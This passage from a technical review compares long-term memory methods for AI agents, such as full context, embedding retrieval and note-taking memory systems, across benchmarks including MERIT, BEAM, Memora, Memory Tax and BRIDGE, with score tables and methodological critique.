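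Full-context runs did far better on MERIT than on StateMemBench, where DeepSeek scored 15%. MERIT's histories are very short, and each new value replaces the old one, so the agent only has to use the latest value. In StateMemBench, the agent has to recalculate a total that nobody has corrected. Full context was less reliable in MERIT when a task needed several facts at once, and GPT-4.1-mini's score in customer support fell to 60%.

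Combining the fact store with embedding retrieval did worse on changed facts than the fact store alone, because retrieval brought back the old values. Implementation quality also mattered. A summary that only cut off old text scored 0–15% on changed facts, while one written by a model scored 70–100%.

### Retrieved but not used

For GPT-4.1-mini with embedding retrieval, the current value was in the prompt in 55 of the changed-fact tests, and the agent acted on it in 30 of those 55 tests. The paper's statement that agents act on a correctly retrieved value only 55% of the time comes from this result. It applies to one older model and one kind of memory, and with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%. The automatic check also missed some uses of a value. A person who reviewed 100 episodes disagreed with the check in seven, and in all seven the agent had used the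 value.

The published success rates imply about 60 tests and 30 failures, so the prompt contained the right value in roughly 25 of the failures. Better search could hardly have prevented those. The prompt often contained the old value too, with nothing to show which was newer, and the agent sometimes chose the old one or asked the user. Adding dates to retrieved passages might fix much of this, but Mishra and Mishra did not test it.

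An agent can also have good reasons not to act. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 75% on changed refunds with the full history. It quoted the right amounts but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying, because the only evidence for the new amount was the customer's word and its own earlier confirmation. A real company might prefer that, although MERIT counts it as a failure.

Agents may also fail earlier, by not consulting their memory. Patronus AI's *Introducing MEMTRACK* compared agents with and without Mem0 or Zep, another memory system, and found that neither made a significant difference. The company thinks the models probably failed to call the memory tools effectively.

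### The cost of replaying everything

In MERIT's simplest customer-support tasks, full context cost $0.00126 per episode, compared with $0.00066 for the fact store and $0.00046 without memory. Mishra and Mishra conclude that replaying everything is never economical, because the best alternative in each domain yielded 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar.

This measure favours cheap systems even when mistakes are expensive. On changed refunds, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 100% of the time with full context and 93% with the fact store. Full context cost an extra $0.0006 per episode, so it would pay for itself if a failed refund cost the company more than about one cent. That calculation holds only for short histories, because MERIT's tasks have at most six brief episodes and each additional episode makes all later prompts longer.

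## BEAM and Memora: histories of millions of tokens and several months

MERIT's histories are short enough to reread with little compute, but people who use an assistant every day build up far more text. *ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) estimates that an hour of conversation a day produces about 100,000 tokens in four weeks. At that rate, a user would fill a million-token window in about nine months.

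### The first 150 conversations

ConvoMem has 75,336 questions about a user's earlier conversations with an assistant. The history contains between 2 and 300 conversations, and an answer can depend on up to six messages. In one example, a user buys 50 shares in a company, later buys another 30, then sells 20 and asks how many are left. Other questions require the assistant to make an unstated connection, such as recognizing that it shouldn't suggest a hike to someone who recently mentioned a broken ankle.

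Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce compared Mem0 with Gemini 2.5 models that read the whole history. On histories of up to 150 conversations, the full-context models answered 70–82% of the hardest multi-message questions correctly, and Mem0 answered 30–45%. The gap was widest when the evidence was spread across many messages. With 300 conversations, the full-context models scored 84% on facts from one message and 83% on facts spread over six, while Mem0 fell from 61% to 25%.

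The paper recommends using the full history for up to 150 conversations, a limit based on cost and speed rather than accuracy. Full-context accuracy fell from 82% to about 65% as histories grew, but it stayed well above Mem0's. With 300 conversations, each full-context answer cost up to 9 cents and took 23 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a cent and 3 to 7 seconds for Mem0.

According to the paper's subtitle, the first 150 conversations "don't need RAG", but Mem0 searches extracted facts rather than the original messages. Embedding retrieval scored twice as high as Mem0 on AMA-Bench, so it might have narrowed the gap here.

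Full context also needs a capable model. With 300 conversations and six pieces of evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.4%, Flash 83.4% and the cheaper Flash Lite 52.2%.

Pakhomov and colleagues also tried splitting the history into blocks of ten conversations, extracting the relevant parts of each block and answering from the extracts. On questions with unstated connections, this raised Flash's score from 63.5% to 70.8% when the answer needed one message, but lowered it from 65.5% to 57.7% when the answer needed two. A likely reason is that a remark can look irrelevant until the model sees another remark from a different block.

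### BEAM: up to 10 million tokens

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a set of 100 invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Twenty have about 100,000 tokens, 35 have 500,000, 35 have a million and 10 have 10 million. Language models wrote each conversation from a detailed plot, and the 10-million-token conversations link ten plots about the same user.

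Each conversation comes with two questions to test each of ten abilities. The model must extract facts, use updated facts, put events in order, work out time spans, summarise, combine facts from several places, follow standing instructions, respect preferences, notice contradictions, and decline to answer when the conversation lacks the information. For most questions, a judge model gives full, half or no credit for each element the answer should contain.

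Tavakoli and colleagues compared full-context runs, embedding retrieval of the five best-matching exchanges, and their own memory system, LIGHT. These are the average scores out of 100 for two of the four models, both with windows of a million tokens:

| Conversation length | GPT-4.1-nano, full context | GPT-4.1-nano, retrieval | GPT-4.1-nano, LIGHT | Gemini 2.0 Flash, full context | Gemini 2.0 Flash, retrieval | Gemini 2.0 Flash, LIGHT |
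|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23.9 | 30.9 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 |
| 500,000 | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| 1 million | 19.1 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 19.9 | 27.1 | 28.4 |
| 10 million | 10.9 | 21.8 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 19.2 |

No model in the test accepts 10 million tokens, so the full-context runs used the most recent part of the conversation that fitted. For these two models, that was about the last tenth, which holds 2.4% of the evidence. The scores in the bottom row therefore mostly reflect the missing text. Gemini earned 7.5 of its 12.2 points on questions where the right response is to say that the information is absent.

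A million-token conversation roughly fits in the context window, so models given the full context had nearly all the evidence. They used it badly, scoring 7 to 11 points lower than with retrieval.

Retrieval also scored higher for three of the four models at 100,000 tokens, but much of that lead came from questions with no answer in the conversation. A model given only five exchanges is more likely to respond that the information is missing. Without those questions, retrieval's average lead at 100,000 tokens shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.4. At a million tokens, the two models in the table still score about 8 points higher with retrieval when those questions are excluded.

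### How LIGHT works

LIGHT gives the answering model three kinds of material:

- Passages from an index. After each exchange, a language model writes a summary and a list of entities with their attributes. LIGHT searches these descriptions but returns the original text.
- The most recent exchanges, which Tavakoli and colleagues call working memory.
- A scratchpad of important facts, which a model updates after every exchange. When it exceeds 30,000 tokens, another model compresses it to 15,000. Before each answer, a filter removes the parts that have nothing to do with the question.

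They removed one part at a time, using Qwen2.5-32B as the backbone:

| Version | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LIGHT | 31.1 | 31.6 | 30.9 | 23.8 |
| Without index search | 31.1 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 15.3 |
| Without scratchpad | 30.0 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 20.2 |
| Without recent exchanges | 32.7 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 18.1 |
| Without filter | 28.9 | 29.4 | 26.9 | 15.5 |

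The index made no difference at 100,000 tokens, probably because the scratchpad can hold most of what matters in a conversation of that size. At 10 million tokens, removing the index lowered the score by 8.5 points.

Including the recent exchanges slightly lowered scores at lengths up to a million tokens but apparently raised them by 5.7 points at 10 million. This gain is odd because the end of those conversations contains so little evidence. With only 200 questions at this length, the scores seem unstable. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered LIGHT's score from 23.8 to 17.1, but retrieving 15 raised it to 25.3.

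At 10 million tokens, LIGHT scored between 2.4 points below and 2.7 points above plain retrieval, differences that are therefore too small to mean much. At the three shorter lengths, it led retrieval by 1.3 to 4.2 points with all four models. It had the advantage of a scratchpad in addition to its five passages.

### Several facts at once, and contradictions

One multi-hop question is how many banks the user considered for a mortgage. The model has to find both Halkbank and Ziraat Bank, which came up at different times. This is closer to counting than to the shipping example, where the first fact supplies the search term for the second. These are the average multi-hop scores for all four models:

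| Conversation length | Full context | Retrieval | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 19 | 21 | 31 |
| 500,000 | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| 1 million | 11 | 21 | 23 |
| 10 million | 3 | 9 | 13 |

LIGHT's notes helped most in the shortest conversations. In conversations of a million tokens, LIGHT had lost most of its lead over retrieval, whose score had hardly changed.

Contradictions were harder still, and no method scored above 5.3 at any length. In one conversation, a user claims never to have attended a property webinar but elsewhere describes one. When the user asks about it, a model has to point out the contradiction, give both statements and ask which is right to get a perfect score. A model that just answers yes or no gets little or no credit.

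### BEAM with newer models

A rerun by other researchers suggests these contradiction scores depended heavily on the set-up. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that BEAM's released instructions for the judge model left out the question whose answer it was grading. They added the question and tested the 100,000-token conversations with Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025. On contradictions, the best plain retrieval scored 53.8 and the best memory systems 56.2. The models and prompts also differed from the original test, so the correction may explain only part of the rise.

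Full context did no better than before, scoring 24.4 overall, compared with 56.2 for the best plain retrieval and 53.9 for the best of six memory systems. Zhou and colleagues capped the history at 100,000 tokens, which probably removed the start of some conversations. But the oldest fifth of these conversations contains only 11% of the evidence, so the missing text can't explain a gap of 32 points.

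The oracle run with the original messages scored more than 20 points above the best search result. Search therefore still missed a lot, though it did far better than supplying everything.

In *SelfMem*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran BEAM with GPT-5.4-nano on conversations of up to a million tokens. At 100,000 tokens, full context scored 20.5, Mem0 28.2 and embedding retrieval 33.9. The longer conversations exceeded the limits for a full-context run, but retrieval scored 34.6 at 500,000 tokens and 32.0 at a million.

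SelfMem scored 50.4, 48.7 and 45.4 at the three lengths. It lets a model search the transcript with database queries and choose what to put in its notes. SelfMem's developers ran the comparison themselves, and their retrieval baseline received only five individual messages, so SelfMem's lead of 13 to 17 points may be overstated.

BEAM scores from different teams are hard to compare. The developers of one memory product reported in *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) that they had first graded the event-ordering questions by the wrong rule, which inflated their total by about four points. In *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, Kim and Koch (2026) found that scores on 1,100 BEAM questions rose as they supplied more passages, with smaller gains at the highest passage counts, but their audit of the scoring did not settle whether the answers were correct. A vendor's headline figure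 deserves even more caution because the vendor chooses the settings and profits from a high score.

### When full context stops being enough

The ConvoMem and BEAM results for short histories seem to conflict. Full context easily beat Mem0 in ConvoMem, but Mem0 beat full context in both reruns of BEAM at 100,000 tokens. Since both comparisons used Mem0, the choice of memory system can't be the main reason for the conflict.

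The models and questions probably matter more. Pakhomov and colleagues kept only questions that models could answer reliably when given the evidence directly, which removes much of the reasoning difficulty. Their main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the BEAM reruns used smaller models. Flash Lite's poor results in ConvoMem show how much model size can matter. None of these tests used a leading 2026 model on a full BEAM conversation, so the length at which such a model would do better with retrieval is unknown.

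A larger window would fix the failures at 10 million tokens that come from missing text, but not the failures at 100,000 or a million tokens. Someone who talks to an assistant for an hour a day would take more than seven years to reach 10 million tokens. An agent could reach that total in about 35 tasks like the web research in AMA-Bench.

### Memora: three months of changing facts

BEAM mainly varies the length of the history. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced Memora, in which longer histories also contain more changes. Memora simulates ten professionals, each talking to an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions and 1,171 changes (additions, updates and deletions). A typical quarterly question depends on 28 sessions and 15 changes.

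There are three tasks. Remembering means reporting current information, such as a to-do list. Reasoning means combining several records, for example, to work out how much of a food budget is left. Recommending means suggesting something that fits the user's current tastes.

In one example of a remembering task, a researcher adds three items to a to-do list: plan for a conference, visit the library and prepare lecture materials. In later sessions, the researcher reports finishing the first two. When the researcher then asks for the list, the correct answer contains only the lecture preparation.

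The scoring rule, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), rewards current information and penalises outdated information:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ · (1 − FAA))

λ = F / (P + F)

MPA is the share of current items that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. P and F are the numbers of current and outdated items that the judges check. The to-do list has one current item and two outdated ones, so λ is 2/3. A list with only the lecture materials scores 1. A list that also includes the library visit scores 1 − 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.67, and a list of all three items scores 0.33. An answer without the lecture materials scores zero, whatever else it contains.

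Uddin and colleagues gave four models as much of the history as their windows allowed. They also tested six memory systems, all with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone. These are the scores out of 100, with reasoning switched on for the first four rows:

| System | Remembering, week | Remembering, quarter | Recommending, quarter | Reasoning, week | Reasoning, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
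| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6 | 19.1 | 51.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0 | 18.1 | 50.8 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9 | 17.1 | 47.7 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| A-MEM | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| Nemori | 65.1 | 33.8 | 41.7 | 18.7 | 6.5 |
| MemoryOS | 51.8 | 25.1 | 44.0 | 20.7 | 5.5 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 38.5 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 |

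Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a summary by the same team, says even the strongest systems reach only the low 20s on remembering over three months. That is true of the models reading the history, but A-MEM, LangMem and Nemori scored between 34 and 41. The four models did better than most of the memory systems at making recommendations, perhaps partly because they are stronger than GPT-4o-mini. A suggestion can also suit the user's tastes even if the model has missed some relevant sessions.

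Reasoning scores were low everywhere. LangMem did best, with 30 over a week and 11 over a quarter. Reasoning is difficult partly because a single missing expense, for example, makes a budget calculation wrong. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 reasoning errors by the best memory system and found that all of them involved missing information. By contrast, 16 of 25 recommending errors came from outdated preferences.

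### Missing text or poor use of it

As histories grew from a week to a quarter, the penalty for outdated information in models without reasoning fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points, out of 300 for the three tasks together. Uddin and colleagues explain that the longer histories no longer fit in the prompt, so old and new facts alike dropped out. For memory systems, the penalty rose from 18.2 to 29.5, because they kept retrieving facts that they should have revised or deleted.

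But missing text cannot explain the models' low scores over a single week. Messages in the published examples average about 20 tokens, which would make a week's history roughly 50,000 tokens and a quarter's about 600,000. GPT-5.2 should have had room for the whole week, yet it scored 25.7 on remembering, while A-MEM scored 71.8 with a much weaker backbone. The gap is so large that how the experimenters supplied the history may also have contributed.

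Genies spot-checked newer models using only the simulated academic researcher, and they did about as badly. Claude Fable 5, whose window holds a million tokens, scored 22.5 on remembering over a week and 22.1 over a quarter. With reasoning, it scored 26.5 and 25.2. If running out of space were the main problem, the weekly scores should have been much higher. Over a quarter, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22 to 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 to 18.

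On the reasoning task, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero at all three lengths, with reasoning on or off. Fable 5 scored 10 over a month with reasoning off, 5 over a quarter with it on, and zero in its other runs. If Memora divides its questions evenly, this persona has only five reasoning questions for a week or a month and ten for a quarter. Each of Fable 5's scores above zero would then be half credit on one question. The zeros are weak evidence too, since a model that solves 10% of such questions would fail all five about 59% of the time.

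## Memory Tax: memory systems against plain retrieval from the same history

In the BEAM reruns, memory systems beat models that had the history in their prompts, but so did a plain search of the original messages. A memory system takes far more computation to build than a search index, because a language model has to read the whole history and write notes on it. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the notes lead to better answers than the original text does. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Tax* with 11 memory systems, three benchmarks and three backbone models.

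### Ninety of 99 comparisons

In LongMemEval-s, the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 chat sessions. The task in PersonaMem-v2 is to choose which of four replies best suits a user whose preferences came up in passing. MINT-Eval uses histories, such as code commits and successive versions of wiki pages, in which many similar things change. A typical history has 115,000 to 139,000 tokens.

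The retrieval system cuts the history into passages of about 1,000 characters and runs BM25 and embedding search in parallel. A reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together to score the passage's relevance, then keeps about half of the results. In a stronger version, the backbone checks these passages and writes a second query if something is missing. The shipping clerk's assistant needed this second search to get from the parcel to the Corvina.

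These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark and backbone | Full context | One search | Two searches | Median memory system | Best memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-s, Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 71.0 |
| LongMemEval-s, Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4 | 77.6 | 81.4 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| LongMemEval-s, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| PersonaMem-v2, Qwen3.5-4B | 30.1 | 37.2 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
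| PersonaMem-v2, Qwen3.6-27B | 45.4 | 46.8 | 48.7 | 46.7 | 50.2 |
| PersonaMem-v2, GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| MINT-Eval, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.9 | 25.8 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 27.0 |
| MINT-Eval, Qwen3.6-27B | 28.7 | 28.6 | 33.1 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| MINT-Eval, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.7 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 27.8 | 38.4 |

Memory systems scored below the two-search version of plain retrieval in 90 of 99 comparisons. The second search accounts for part of this gap: against a single search, memory systems scored lower in 75 comparisons, higher in 22 and tied in two.

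The reranker and the combined search matter as well. With Qwen3.6-27B, nine of the 11 memory systems beat embedding search alone on LongMemEval-s, where it scored 72.6%, and four beat it on each of the other two benchmarks. Yuan, Su and Yao, in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, found a similar sensitivity on LoCoMo, where average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method. A memory system can therefore show a real gain over a basic search that a better search would erase. He and colleagues also checked the papers behind their 11 systems and several other influential ones, and found only three that reported results for plain retrieval.

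The set-up favoured retrieval in one way. He and colleagues adjusted most memory systems so that the backbone saw at least as large a share of the memory store as it saw of the history under plain retrieval. But when the store is small, that share contains very little text. With GPT-5.6 Luna on LongMemEval-s, LightMem's share comes to about 340 tokens per question, compared with 2,300 for a single search of the original history. LightMem might have done better with more of its notes in the prompt.

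Building the notes took many tokens. For 100 LongMemEval-s questions, A-MEM used about 175 million tokens, while two-search retrieval used 0.65 million. This benchmark has only one question per history, so each set of notes is used only once. PersonaMem-v2 has about 23 questions per history, and there A-MEM used about 15 times as many tokens as retrieval.

### Gains, losses and net value

Average scores can hide that two systems fail on different questions, so He and colleagues compare a memory system with a single search question by question. Memory benefit is the share of questions that only the memory system answers correctly, and memory tax is the share that only the single search answers correctly. Net value is benefit minus tax.

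For example, on the 500 LongMemEval-s questions, the single search answered 388 correctly and SimpleMem with Qwen3.6-27B answered 368. Both were right on 328 questions.

- Benefit: 368 − 328 = 40 questions, or 8%.
- Tax: 388 − 328 = 60 questions, or 12%.
- Net value: 40 − 60 = −20 questions, or −4%.

The net loss of 20 questions is about twice its standard error (√(40 + 60) = 10), so it is probably real. The published scores allow the same calculation for other cases with this backbone. The last column shows the net value when software also searched the original history and reranked the passages it found together with the notes.

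| System and benchmark | Benefit | Tax | Net value | Net value with original text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem, LongMemEval-s | 8.0 | 12.0 | −4.0 | +5.2 |
| MemoryOS, LongMemEval-s | 7.2 | 11.4 | −4.2 | −1.2 |
| Mem-T, LongMemEval-s | 8.2 | 10.8 | −2.6 | +2.4 |
| SimpleMem, PersonaMem-v2 | 11.1 | 11.2 | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| MemoryOS, PersonaMem-v2 | 18.5 | 17.1 | +1.4 | +6.2 |
| Mem-T, PersonaMem-v2 | 10.5 | 15.2 | −4.7 | +2.2 |

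Adding the original text improved all six results, and four of the six combined systems also scored higher than the two-search version. The notes evidently contain useful information, but they lower scores most when they replace the history.

Benefit and tax also partly reflect chance, because any two systems will disagree on some questions by luck. If two systems guess independently on a four-option question, each will be the only correct one 18.75% of the time. Such guessing could explain much of MemoryOS's large benefit and tax on PersonaMem-v2. Comparing two versions of plain retrieval in the same way would show how much disagreement to expect, but He and colleagues give no such figures.

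### Where the losses arise

Some information disappears when a model writes the notes. One user mentioned that 500 points at FreshMart earn a $5 discount. Memory-R2 recorded the 500-point offer without the discount amount, and the backbone answered "$1". Annotators traced 500 messages into the notes and found that Memory-R2 had lost some or all of the information in 27% of the messages, while MemoryOS had kept 98% intact.

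MemoryOS still scored below plain retrieval on LongMemEval-s, so keeping the facts is not enough. Notes can also make facts harder to find. A system may split one message into several notes and rank the crucial one low, bury the fact in a long user profile, or reword it so it no longer resembles the question. MAGMA and LightMem did almost as well with the right notes as with the right original messages, but far worse when they had to find the notes themselves.

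Changing the answering model also affected many memory systems more than it affected plain retrieval. That could matter for an assistant that keeps its notes after the model that wrote them is replaced.

The gains come from similar rewriting. In one history, a user mentions fixing a fence "three weeks ago" and, elsewhere, trimming goats' hooves "about two weeks ago". Asked which came first, the backbone answered wrongly with plain retrieval, although the retrieved passages included the remark about the fence. SimpleMem had converted both remarks to dates and answered correctly. PlugMem collected a family's ages from three sessions and correctly gave their average as 59.6. But PlugMem's notes can preserve bad reasoning. One note about a festival that took place three weeks ago counted the same three weeks twice, and the backbone answered "6 weeks ago".

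PlugMem and Mem-T were the only memory systems that beat two-search retrieval on MINT-Eval, in four cases between them. With GPT-5.6 Luna they led by 3 to 4 points, perhaps partly because a note describing a code change in ordinary language is easier to find than the code itself. But putting the whole history in the prompt scored higher than both.

### Raw-RAG: one search, done well

In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a similar retrieval system, Raw-RAG, with a different set of systems. Raw-RAG splits the history into overlapping 256-token pieces, uses embedding search to find the 128 closest, and returns the 15 that a reranker scores highest. No language model processes the history before the question arrives.

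| Benchmark and backbone | Raw-RAG | Best memory system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 89.07 | MemMachine, 88.12 | +0.95 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.70 | EverMemOS, 93.05 | +0.65 |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53 | Memora, 87.40 | +0.13 |
| MEME, GPT-4o-mini | 39.30 | MemMachine, 37.06 | +2.24 |
| MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.19 | MemMachine, 44.71 | −1.52 |
| MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 48.32 | Memora, 43.84 | +4.48 |
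| MemoryAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41 | Memora, 47.88 | +5.53 |

Raw-RAG ranks first in six of the seven settings, but its lead on LongMemEval is less than one question out of 500. MemMachine, the closest rival in three settings, also stores the original conversation. On PersonaMem-v2, which Bao and colleagues report separately, Raw-RAG ranks third, 3.6 points behind EverMemOS. Memora here is a memory system, not the benchmark of the same name.

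A more controlled test kept Raw-RAG's search and answering model and changed only what it indexed or how it gathered passages. On MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini, replacing the text with short extracted facts lowered the score from 48.3% to 28.7%. Part of this drop came from tasks the model had to learn from examples, because a list of separate facts doesn't show how the examples work. Adding summaries or a graph instead lowered the score to about 42.5%.

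Bao and colleagues also examined Mem0's update step, which is meant to replace outdated facts. On LoCoMo, only 1.9% of its decisions changed or deleted a stored fact. When they switched off updates and deletions, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. LoCoMo has few changing facts, so this result does not show that outdated facts are harmless.

### The answer without the path to it

Raw-RAG's main advantage was in finding evidence. It retrieved sufficient evidence for 45% of MemoryAgentBench's questions, compared with 19–40% for six memory systems. When the evidence was sufficient, the backbone model answered 80–90% of those questions correctly with every system, and Raw-RAG was in the middle of that range.

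The evidence for a multi-step question has to include more than the answer. In MEME's blood-pressure example, it must include the name of the new medicine, the rule for switching to it, and the message reporting the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues call this the dependency path. For facts that simply change over time, the path is the order of the changes.

They had a language model check both parts for MEME's tracking and cascade questions:

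| System | Required values found | Values and path found | Share of found values that came with a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-RAG | 90.5% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| MemMachine | 84.9% | 48.1% | 56.7% |
| Mem0 | 81.1% | 38.6% | 47.7% |
| MemOS | 88.3% | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| MemU | 59.1% | 5.7% | 9.6% |

MemOS retrieved the values almost as often as Raw-RAG but retrieved a complete path much less often. A short note such as "the user takes medicine X" leaves out the condition that made it true.

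However, retrieving a complete path did not lead to many correct answers on cascade questions. Judging from the percentages, there were 264 questions, 100 on tracking and 164 on cascades, and Raw-RAG retrieved a complete path for 149 of them. At most 100 of those were tracking questions, so at least 49 were cascade questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered six cascade questions correctly, and GPT-4o-mini answered seven.

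When DeepSeek received only the relevant messages, it answered 82% of the cascades correctly, so it could do the reasoning. But the other retrieved passages may have misled it, or the model checking the paths may have accepted some it should have rejected. With the full transcript, DeepSeek scored 48% on cascades, while no memory system exceeded 9%. Across all of MEME, it scored 63.2% with the full transcript, about 20 points more than with Raw-RAG. GPT-4o-mini scored lower with the full transcript (29.3%) than with Raw-RAG (39.3%). So a better model can reverse the ranking of full context and retrieval on the same questions.

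Bao and colleagues then tested whether better search could rescue the memory systems. They used the known answers to select the best evidence from each system's entire store, up to 5,000 tokens, and compared it with evidence selected in the same way from the original messages, which scored 61.6%. These are the MEME scores with GPT-4o-mini:

| System | Own search | Best evidence from its store |
|---|---|---|
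| Raw-RAG | 39.3% | 57.5% |
| MemMachine | 37.1% | 57.5% |
| EverMemOS | 21.6% | 51.6% |
| EMem | 33.8% | 48.4% |
| MemOS | 30.2% | 45.1% |
| Mem0 | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| MemU | 19.9% | 31.1% |

The model also received more helpful instructions in the second test, so not all of the gain comes from better evidence. Even so, Mem0 gained only 4.5 points, which suggests that its store no longer held much of what the questions needed. EverMemOS gained 30 points, so much of its problem was finding or using what it had kept. Raw-RAG discards nothing and still scored 4 points below the original messages, so a gap of that size doesn't indicate lost information.

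### BRIDGE and rules that nobody repeats

All these tests use questions about the past. But a user who once said that every public web endpoint needs rate limiting may later ask for a new endpoint and expect the assistant to remember the rule. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the real differences between memory designs appear in cases like this.

The paper's own system, BRIDGE, is deliberately simple. It divides the history into blocks, usually one session each, and a language model writes a note on each block. Software searches both the notes and the original text, picks ten blocks and presents them in order, three as original text and seven as notes. The notes make BRIDGE a small memory system rather than plain retrieval.

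On recall tests, BRIDGE roughly matched the best published systems. It scored 1.4 points below the leader on LongMemEval-s and 2.5 points above LIGHT on BEAM's 100,000-token conversations. The two studies scored BEAM's event ordering differently, and without that category LIGHT leads by 1.5 points. On EverMemBench, with histories of about a million tokens, BRIDGE beat the best memory system by about 6 points but trailed a full-context run by 7 with Gemini 3 Flash.

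Liu and colleagues then wrote five tests of 20 scenarios each, in which the final request never mentions what the assistant has to remember:

- **Rule:** a user says in passing that public endpoints need rate limiting, then asks for a password-reset endpoint.
- **Ban:** a user says that the team has banned Python's `eval()` after a security incident, then asks for code that computes whatever formula a visitor types in.
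- **Style:** several sessions contain code with the same conventions, which nobody states, and the user asks for more code.
- **Procedure:** the user handles four incidents in the same steps, then asks how to handle a fifth.
- **Conversation:** the rule test continues over five turns, and the assistant has to be following the rule at the end.

All four memory systems used the same answering model. The last column is a full-context run with a stronger model.

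| Test | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | Stronger model, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 40% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 90% |
| Ban | 75% | 90% | 65% | 55% | 95% |
| Style | 46% | 47% | 76% | 81% | 95% |
| Procedure | 50% | 55% | 49% | 88% | 84% |
| Conversation | 55% | 75% | 70% | 40% | 95% |

LangMem did best on the three tests with a stated rule because it extracts separate facts. It stores "public endpoints need rate limiting" as its own entry, which makes the rule easy to notice, but it has no statement to extract when nobody has described a coding style. BRIDGE did best on the two tests with an unstated pattern because its notes describe a session's work as a whole, which preserves the sequence of steps, though a rule becomes one remark among many.

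This is the best evidence so far that writing notes in a particular form can help. LangMem's 45-point lead on rules is large, and both differences stayed in the same direction with other answering models, other graders and scenarios from medicine, law and finance. Their size is less certain, because BRIDGE's 33-point lead on procedures shrank to between 4 and 16 points under two other graders. The main results also lack a run without memory for comparison, and a competent model would probably avoid `eval()` and check the error logs during an incident without being told.

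LangMem's advantage on rules may also come more from how it presents them than from how it stores them. BRIDGE found the right block in all 20 rule scenarios, and in 12 of its 13 failures the model had the user's exact words in the prompt. Liu and colleagues added a step that copied any standing rules from the retrieved notes to the top of the prompt. In a new run, this raised the score from 52.6% to 94.7%, while an ordinary summary lowered it to 40.0%. The agents in MERIT similarly failed to act on values that retrieval had supplied.

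LangMem also lost its lead when the other sessions covered topics close to the rule, which makes a separate entry stand out less. Its score fell from 83% to 43% on these harder scenarios, about level with BRIDGE's 44%.

Always choosing the right memory for each request would average 82.8% over the five tests, compared with 69.2% for LangMem alone. But a classifier that read only the request did no better than always predicting the more common type, because the request contains no clue to the rule or pattern it depends on.

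### From conversations to harder reasoning

Raw-RAG's results depend on questions that a model can usually answer once it has the evidence. RECON's questions are harder, and models failed most of them even when retrieval had found every entry needed. Notes that record how facts depend on each other might fix this, but notes that only preserve facts would not. RECON's memory systems scored highest on questions involving withdrawn evidence, though those scores are hard to reconcile.

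The advantage of plain retrieval also varies with the task. In a separate test, He and colleagues used a method that picks the two rarest words in a question and returns passages containing them. It answered 59% of LoCoMo's questions, but only 29% of AMA-Bench's and 20% of MINT-Eval's. A memory system can add little where such a crude search works. It could add much more on MINT-Eval, but most of the memory systems did not.

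He and colleagues tested agents that learn from earlier tasks, comparing four memory methods with retrieval of the transcripts of the two most similar past tasks. Over six benchmarks, the methods beat retrieval in nine of 24 comparisons and tied in one. On a customer-service test, the agent completed 78% of tasks with G-Memory, which stores general insights alongside condensed transcripts, compared with 69% with retrieval and 61% without memory. It completed 51% with ReasoningBank, which had been the best single system for tool use in EvoMemBench. The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a far smaller model than EvoMemBench's DeepSeek-V3.2, and may have written or followed the lessons less well. On a shopping test, the agent did no better with retrieval or any of the four methods than it did without memory.

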